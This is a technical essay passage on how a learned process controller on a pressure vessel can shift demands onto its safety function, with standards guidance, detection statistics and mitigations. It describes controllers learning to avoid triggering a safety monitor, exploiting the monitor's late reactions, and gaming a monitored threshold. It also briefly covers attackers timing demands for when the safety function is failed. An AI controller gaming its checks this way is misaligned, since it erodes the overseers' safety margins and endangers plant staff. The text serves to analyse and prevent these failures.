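Training can also change the kind of demand. *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework* (2022) describes a learned controller that trains together with a separate safety controller and learns to avoid activating it. Fewer activations are normally an improvement, but the learned controller adapts to the safety controller's actual behavior, including any late or missed reactions.

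Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found evidence of this problem in simulated automated driving. A learned controller drove the vehicle, and a separate monitor triggered emergency action when it detected a hazard. Improving the controller could make the monitor less effective. In some cases, further training made the controller's own behaviour safer but the vehicle as a whole less safe.

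Something similar could happen on the vessel. Suppose its safety function handles slow pressure rises well, but the shutdown valve closes too late in half of fast surges. Retraining the controller removes most of the slow rises, because they led to trips and lost production, but it also moves the process to a state where fast surges are more common.

| | Slow rises a year | Fast surges a year | Accidents a year |
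|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 10 | 0.02 | 0.033 |
| After retraining | 1 | 0.1 | 0.054 |

Demands fall by almost 90%, while accidents rise by about 65%. This can happen without the controller intending to avoid the safety function, as long as training penalises trips and a surge that the function handles too slowly looks no worse in the simulation than one it stops. It is unclear whether real process controllers do this, because the driving experiment involved a different kind of system and a monitor with different weaknesses.

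### Demands that someone causes deliberately

A person who manipulates a learned controller's inputs or its objective can also influence when demands occur. About one in 220 random demands occurs while the vessel's safety function is in a failed state. If someone knows when the function is unavailable and causes a demand then, that probability is one. A low PFDavg offers no protection against such a demand, because it is an average over time and the demand is not randomly timed.

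The demand rate also loses its meaning. Past trips may show how often upsets and control failures occur, but not how often someone will try to cause an accident or whether they will succeed in influencing the controller. An engineer needs to analyze deliberate attempts separately, rather than add a small allowance to the yearly average, by assuming a demand at the worst possible time and working out what would still prevent the accident.

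## Detecting the shift and preventing it

When a learned controller raises the demand rate, no part of the vessel breaks, so the change will not appear in the maintenance records. Plant staff have to look for it in the trip records and the pressure data.

### How TR 5469 classifies a learned controller

The closest official guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report includes an example scheme that classifies AI by usage level, based on how the AI can affect a safety function.

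| Usage level | Role of the AI | Learning during operation |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | Works inside the safety-related system, with automated decisions (A1) or without (A2) | No |
| B1, B2 | Helps only to develop that system, with the same distinction | No |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | No |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it | Possible |

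The vessel's learned controller fits the example for Level C, an AI technique that increases or decreases the demand rate on a safety system. At this level, engineers may train the controller only offline, before it goes into service. TR 5469 warns that a model that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour engineers tested.

TR 5469 also sorts AI into three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I with existing safety standards, while Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, no adequate methods were known when TR 5469 was published in January 2024, including at Level C. According to TR 5469, deep learning models will probably fall into Class II or III, so a neural network controller could belong in Level C and still have no accepted route to approval.

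The classification does not depend on how much the demand rate changes. According to a note, Level C includes AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure is not critical to the acceptable risk. The vessel's controller doesn't fit that description, because it pushes the hazard rate past the tolerable limit once it raises demands to about 0.23 a year.

The line between Levels C and D is also hard to draw. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an AI system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship takes on fuel, so that operators can act before the concentration triggers the emergency shutdown. Flehmig and colleagues put the system in Level D because a conventional logic solver carries out the shutdown independently. But by helping operators avoid shutdowns, it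 lowers the demand rate, which is the example for Level C.

The choice matters because Level D allows learning during operation. Its definition requires both segregation from the safety function and control of the AI's behaviour, and separate hardware provides only the first. The vessel's controller would belong in Level D only if something besides separate hardware prevented it from changing the demand rate.

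ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is being prepared as a successor to TR 5469 but has not replaced it. According to DIN's project entry, *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3 contains examples, and the comment period for its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. Flehmig and colleagues still described the series as under development in October 2026. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it.

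### Duties to compare demand rates and manage changes

IEC 61511 requires a plant to compare the demand rate in operation with the rate assumed in the risk assessment. *Using Process Historian Data to Understand and Assure Barriers* (Downes and Goteti, 2018) describes how Honeywell does this at two of its chemical units. The paper says the standard also calls for plants to confirm after each trip that the safety function worked, and to reassess the function after a few years of operation. At ten demands a year, the vessel's trip would act about 30 times in three years, so the reassessment alone would come too late.

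API RP 754, the American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice on process safety indicators, includes a count of demands on safety systems. Downes and Goteti interpret it as a recommendation that plants report each trip as a near miss. But a total for the whole plant can hide a change in one function. A plant with 100 safety functions, each with 0.1 demands a year, would average ten demands a year. If one function moves to one demand a year, the total rises only to 10.9. The plant therefore needs to count demands separately for each function.

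Change management rules don't clearly cover retraining a learned controller. The modification procedure in IEC 61511 applies to the safety system, and retraining a controller in the control system doesn't change the safety system. In the United States, a 1992 federal process safety rule also requires plants to manage changes in process technology, equipment and procedures. Each plant has to decide whether a retrained controller counts as such a change.

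In a table of operating limits that Downes and Goteti reproduce, a distillation column has a target pressure of 215 to 240, in the plant's units, and a trip setpoint of 350. Changing the trip setpoint requires formal approval, while operators enter the target pressure themselves. A learned controller would act by adjusting that target. Since the target range limits demands on the trip, it seems sensible to require the same approval for widening the range or installing a new version of the controller as for changing the trip setpoint.

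According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the automotive specification ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving safety requirements partly from functional insufficiencies found during operation. A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming in a system that works as built. Under such a rule, a demand caused by a controller that was working as built would still lead to a new requirement for that controller.

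In December 2025, the US cyber security agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and several partners issued principles for AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical processes. They call for human oversight and fail-safe arrangements, which a plant could cite to justify a fallback controller.

### What Honeywell found in its plant records

Downes and Goteti looked for faults in the pressure control loops of ten similar distillation columns over more than three and a half years. They found one, which occurred soon after start-up and was probably due to an installation problem. That is one fault in 35 column-years, or 0.029 per column per year.

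Downes and Goteti call one fault in 35 column-years about ten times better than the usual assumption, but it is only 3.5 times better than the customary rate of 0.1 faults per column per year. At the customary rate, there would still be a 14% chance of one fault or none in 35 column-years. Downes and Goteti consider the sample too small to justify changing the assumption.

The figure also counts control loop faults rather than trips, so it leaves out demands that a working controller causes. To detect those, the plant has to count how often the pressure reaches the setpoint, whatever the cause.

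Counting every trip as a demand does not work either. At the same site, six analysers that monitored heat-exchanger tubes for leaks tripped 30 times in five weeks, a rate of more than 300 a year. Tests and inspections after each trip found no leak, so there were no demands in those five weeks, although the trip count would put these functions far into high-demand mode.

The opposite mistake is more likely with a learned controller. If the pressure touches 30.2 bar for a few seconds and nothing seems wrong with the process, a busy operator might log the trip as spurious. Comparing the two pressure transmitters helps to show whether it was. If both reached 30 bar, the trip was a demand, but if only the safety function's transmitter did, that transmitter has probably drifted or failed.

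The same records can show the condition of the safety function. Honeywell measures how long its shutdown valves take to close and treats a rising time as an early sign of sticking. Its software also flags a transmitter whose signal has stopped varying, and any period in which operators have bypassed a function. On the columns, the bypasses totalled about 24 hours over the whole period. At the vessel, such records could show whether demands tend to arrive while the valve is slow or the trip is bypassed. If they do, the hazard rate would be higher than a calculation from averages would give.

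The first studies at Honeywell used spreadsheets, and Downes and Goteti found this method too slow to continue without extra staff. Automatic analysis takes less work, but someone still has to enter each function's expected behaviour and update it after every change.

### How many demands are enough to show a change

TR 5469 recommends using incident statistics as continuing evidence of safety, with enough data to demonstrate the target failure rate at the required confidence. When demands are rare, the main difficulty is collecting enough data.

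If demands occur independently at an average rate of 0.1 a year, the probability of two or more in one year is

1 − e^(−0.1) × (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.5%

Two demands within a year are therefore strong evidence that the assumed rate is too low. A plant could make it a rule to investigate after the second demand. The table shows how likely this rule is to trigger an investigation within a year.

| True demand rate, per year | Chance of two or more demands in a year |
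|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 0.23 (tolerable hazard rate reached) | 2.3% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 2.4 | 69% |
| 10 | 99.95% |

The rule works well at ten demands a year, when the second demand comes after 2.4 months on average. It works badly between 0.23 and one demand a year, where the vessel's hazard rate is already up to four times the tolerable rate. It can also raise false alarms at a large plant. With 100 functions at 0.1 demands a year each, there is a 37% chance that at least one has two demands in a year. An alarm should therefore start an investigation of the causes, and two demands from the same upset should count as one event.

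Showing that the demand rate is low takes much longer. If the rate is D per year, the probability of no demands in T years is e^(−DT). This falls to 5% when DT is about 3, so three years without a demand show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one a year. Any demand in that time lengthens the period needed.

| Demands observed | Years needed to show a rate below 1 a year | Years needed to show a rate below 0.23 a year |
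|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 13 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 21 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 27 |

Even a function with a true demand rate of 0.1 a year has a 26% chance of at least one demand in its first three years. Three years without a demand show that the function is in low-demand mode, but not that the vessel meets its tolerable hazard rate.

Evidence collection has to start again after each retraining, because the earlier record describes a different controller. A plant that retrains every three months will never collect three years of evidence on one vessel. It would need 12 similar vessels, all running the same version, to collect three vessel-years before the next retraining. Honeywell's ten columns would take 3.6 months to collect the same amount. Pooling evidence across vessels is valid only if they have similar feeds, margins and upsets.

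Plant staff can compare the demand rates under two controller versions directly, but this also takes several demands. Suppose the old controller had one demand in three years and the new one has three in its first year. If the underlying rate had not changed, each of the four demands would have had a one-in-four chance of falling in the last year. The probability that three or more did is about 5%, so the comparison is only borderline evidence of a difference, even though the observed rate has risen ninefold.

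### Earlier warning from a lower threshold

The vessel's pressure passes lower levels much more often than it passes 30 bar, so the plant can detect a change sooner by counting crossings of a lower level. By Rice's formula, if the normal pressure rises from 24.87 to 25.86 bar, fluctuation takes the pressure past 29 bar 380 times a year instead of about ten, and demands from fluctuation rise from 0.1 to ten a year.

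Suppose the plant raises an alarm when the pressure passes 29 bar three or more times in a week. At the old normal pressure, this rule gives a false alarm about once in 16 years. At the new one, the alarm has a 98% chance of going off in the first week. If the controller raises the normal pressure only to 25.34 bar, which gives one demand a year, the alarm goes off after about two months on average, whereas waiting for a second demand would take about two years.

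The plant should count these crossings on the safety function's transmitter, because the controller's own record would not reveal drift in the controller's transmitter.

The margin to the setpoint gives an even faster warning. Plant staff can put each hour's mean and standard deviation of pressure into Rice's formula to estimate that hour's demand rate. They should then average these rates rather than the pressures, because a few hours close to the setpoint can cause most of the year's demands.

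If the learned controller works behind a safety filter, plant staff can also count how often the filter overrides it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a robotics paper, lists frequent filter activation as a possible sign of shrinking safety margins, even when no single event is a failure. It recommends specifying, for each monitored condition, the underlying assumption, the signal, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority over the response. For the vessel, a rule might require the shift supervisor to return control to the conventional controller within an hour of the third crossing of 29 bar in a week. The paper also warns that monitors can fail, for example through wrong thresholds or too many alerts.

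These early warnings are much less reliable as estimates of the demand rate. The count at 30 bar has to be extrapolated from the counts at 28 and 29 bar, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the tail. With a normal pressure of 25.86 bar, the pressure passes 28 bar about 5,300 times a year and 29 bar 380 times. A Gaussian curve through these counts gives ten demands a year, while an exponential curve gives 27.

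A Gaussian curve can underestimate the demand rate by much more when the margin is wide, because upsets and control loop failures then cause almost all demands. At a normal pressure of 24 bar, the curve predicts 0.0008 demands a year, but the true rate is about 0.13, which is about 160 times higher.

A plant should also avoid training the controller on the same count it uses for monitoring. A controller penalized for reaching 29 bar may learn to hold the pressure at 28.9 bar. The number of crossings would fall, but a smaller surge in the feed would then be enough to raise the pressure to 30 bar.

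### A fixed operating margin

The simplest way to prevent the shift is to cap the target pressure in the control system, where the learned controller cannot change the cap. If the controller outputs a target of 25.5 bar and the cap is 24.87 bar, the control system uses 24.87 bar. The engineer chooses the cap based on the demand rate assumed in the design, and any change to the cap needs formal approval.

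At 50,000 per trip, holding the vessel at 24.87 bar instead of the most profitable 25.51 bar costs about 214,000 a year in lost production, after subtracting the savings on trips. If the controller halves the fluctuation, the most profitable margin is much smaller, and keeping the margin at 5.13 bar costs the plant about 1.3 million a year.

The limit restricts the target but not how much the pressure fluctuates around it. If the controller's other actions raise the standard deviation of the pressure from 1 to 1.2 bar, demands from fluctuation increase from 0.1 to 5.7 a year even though the target is unchanged. The limit also has no effect if the controller bypasses the target by moving the outlet valve directly. A plant can allow for changes in the standard deviation by setting the margin at a multiple of the measured value, for example 5.13. But the margin then shrinks when the controller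 holds the pressure steadier, although overshoots after upsets may be as large as before.

Despite these weaknesses, a fixed margin seems the best first measure for the vessel, because engineers can set it without knowing how the controller learned, and retraining cannot remove it.

### Tighter limits in training

Constraint tightening builds in a margin by training the controller against a limit below the real one, so that small violations of the training limit do not reach the trip setpoint. Bloor and colleagues note that engineers generally adjust individual limits this way when they want to restrict the chance of any violation over a whole run.

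Suppose a trained controller crosses its pressure limit ten times a year because the pressure fluctuates. If the limit is 30 bar, those crossings cause ten demands a year. If the limit is 29 bar, the normal pressure is 1 bar lower and there are only 0.1 demands a year. The lower pressure costs 500,000 a year in lost production, but avoiding 9.9 trips saves 495,000. Tightening the limit therefore costs a net 5,000 a year compared with leaving it at 30 bar. Most of the real cost is the profit lost by not running at the most profitable pressure, as with a fixed margin.

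The measure depends on the simulation, so if the simulated upsets are too small or too rare, the engineer will choose a training limit that is too high. TR 5469 suggests including rare events with serious consequences more often in the input data, in proportion to their risk. On the vessel, that might mean simulating a stuck outlet valve every week instead of once in ten years. The controller would see enough examples to learn from, but stuck valves would count hundreds of times too much in the average reward. The engineer has to correct for this or accept a more cautious controller.

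Nothing enforces the tighter limit once the controller is running. The controller may cross 29 bar more often after a change of feed than it did in training. The engineer also has to check the margin again after every retraining.

### A limiter below the trip setpoint

An independent limiter is a conventional program that overrides the controller before the pressure reaches 30 bar. It might open the outlet valve further or reduce the feed when the pressure passes 29 bar. This loses less production than a full trip and avoids a restart.

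The limiter has to act quickly, because ordinary fluctuation can carry the pressure through the last bar in about a minute and a half, which may be too fast for a large valve. TR 5469 also points out that limiting a controller's output is usually not enough where the process responds slowly, because the unsafe region depends on the state of the process. For example, a half-open outlet valve can be safe at 25 bar but too far closed at 29 bar with the pressure rising.

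According to TR 5469, simple limits can also restrict a learned component so much that its behaviour mimics the limiter, which removes the benefit of having it. If the vessel's controller always commands more pressure than the limiter allows, the limiter in practice controls the pressure.

This is also when a limiter moves the demands onto another layer. Suppose the normal pressure is 25.86 bar and the limiter fails once in 100 times. Fluctuation then causes 0.1 demands a year on the safety function instead of ten, but the limiter has to act 380 times a year, or more than once a day. The risk has fallen, because an accident now requires both the limiter and the safety function to fail. But the safety function's low demand rate depends on the limiter working that often.

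Under IEC 61511, the plant can claim a risk reduction factor of at most ten for such a device, which counts as an ordinary control-system layer. The vessel's calculated demand rate therefore falls from ten to one a year, and the hazard rate is still four times the tolerable value. To claim a factor of 100, the plant would have to build and maintain the limiter as a safety function. With 380 demands a year, that function would be far into high-demand mode.

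Retraining the controller with the limiter in place may also undo the improvement. Trips become rare in the simulation, so the expected penalty for higher pressure falls. Suppose the controller then raises the normal pressure to 26.5 bar. Without the limiter, fluctuation would cause 115 demands a year. With a limiter that fails once in 100 times, the safety function receives 1.15 demands a year, which puts it back in high-demand mode.

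As with a safety filter, a limiter reduces the underlying problem only if the controller learns to avoid triggering it. The plant should therefore track overrides as carefully as trips. It should also give the limiter its own pressure transmitter, so that one faulty reading cannot affect both the limiter and the controller.

### A demand budget

A demand budget is a limit, set in advance, on how many demands may occur before the learned controller is removed from control of the process. TR 5469 describes the necessary architecture, in which a monitor detects unsafe behaviour and switches to a simpler controller built without AI. For the vessel, the second demand within 12 months could trigger the switch.

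The budget may not keep the safety function in low-demand mode if the plant resets it every January and gives control back to the same learned controller. If that controller causes ten demands a year, the second comes after 2.4 months on average, and the conventional controller then runs the vessel for the rest of the year at about 0.27 demands a year. The average is about 2.2 demands a year, which is still high-demand mode and gives a hazard rate about eight times the tolerable value. The learned controller should therefore stay off until engineers have found and corrected the cause.

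Retraining creates another loophole. If the plant installs a new version every quarter and gives each its own budget of two demands, four equally aggressive versions will cause about 6.5 demands a year. Each version needs new evidence that it is safe, but the budget applies to the safety function, so it should carry over between versions.

A limit on the number of demands takes effect only after the safety function has had to act. The plant can also limit how many times the pressure crosses 29 bar, which would stop the vessel's controller after days instead of months.

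The plant loses production while the conventional controller runs, and keeping that controller ready takes work. Operators need practice with it, and its settings have to suit the current feed. Switching too late is risky, and TR 5469 notes that the decision has to leave the backup enough time to reach a safe state despite the inertia of the process. If the outlet valve is already fully open at 29.8 bar and the pressure is still rising, a different controller cannot do more with the same valve.

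A demand budget also gives staff a reason to log a real demand as spurious when one more would shut down a profitable controller. Someone who is not responsible for production should therefore classify the trips.

### A higher price on trips

A larger penalty for trips makes a wider margin more rewarding in training. For the vessel, a penalty of 970,000 per trip would reduce demands from fluctuation to 0.1 a year. The penalty applies only in the training reward, but the wider margin lowers production, as a fixed margin would. If the controller can reduce the fluctuation, however, a penalty lets it use part of the improvement to raise production, and nobody has to choose the margin in advance.

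A price that was right can become wrong when the market changes. If the value of running 1 bar higher doubles, a price of 970,000 leads to about 0.21 demands a year from fluctuation instead of 0.1. To keep the rate at 0.1, the price would also have to double, whereas a fixed margin would not need to change.

Penalizing crossings of 29 bar would give the controller about 100 times as many examples to learn from as penalizing trips. A penalty of about 12,000 per crossing gives the same most profitable normal pressure, 24.87 bar, as a penalty of 970,000 per trip, but only if the fluctuations are Gaussian. A controller could reduce the many small crossings and become worse at handling the few large upsets, so the training should also keep a penalty for trips.

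With a penalty on demands, the final demand rate depends on training, which may not find the best solution. The penalty therefore seems suitable as an addition to a fixed margin, not as a replacement.

### High-demand mode from the start

Engineers who expect a plant to use a learned controller can instead design the safety function for high-demand mode. For the vessel, either adding a suitable relief valve behind the single channel or using two channels with better parts would keep the hazard rate at or below the tolerable value at any demand rate, if wear is ignored.

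The main advantage is that the design no longer relies on an estimate that takes 13 demand-free years to confirm. The design also stays valid when retraining changes the controller, as long as the controller cannot disable the safety function or the layers behind it.

Adding a second transmitter and valve is cheaper and much easier at the design stage than on a running plant, where the work requires a shutdown and may reveal that some devices are certified only for low-demand mode. Two channels also need more testing and cause more spurious trips. A fixed margin that costs 214,000 a year may still be cheaper than the extra hardware, but if the margin costs 1.3 million a year, the hardware would probably pay for itself quickly.

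However, frequent trips wear the valve, and each restart carries risk. A plant that chooses this design still needs a limit on the operating margin, but it can base that limit on the cost of wear and restarts.
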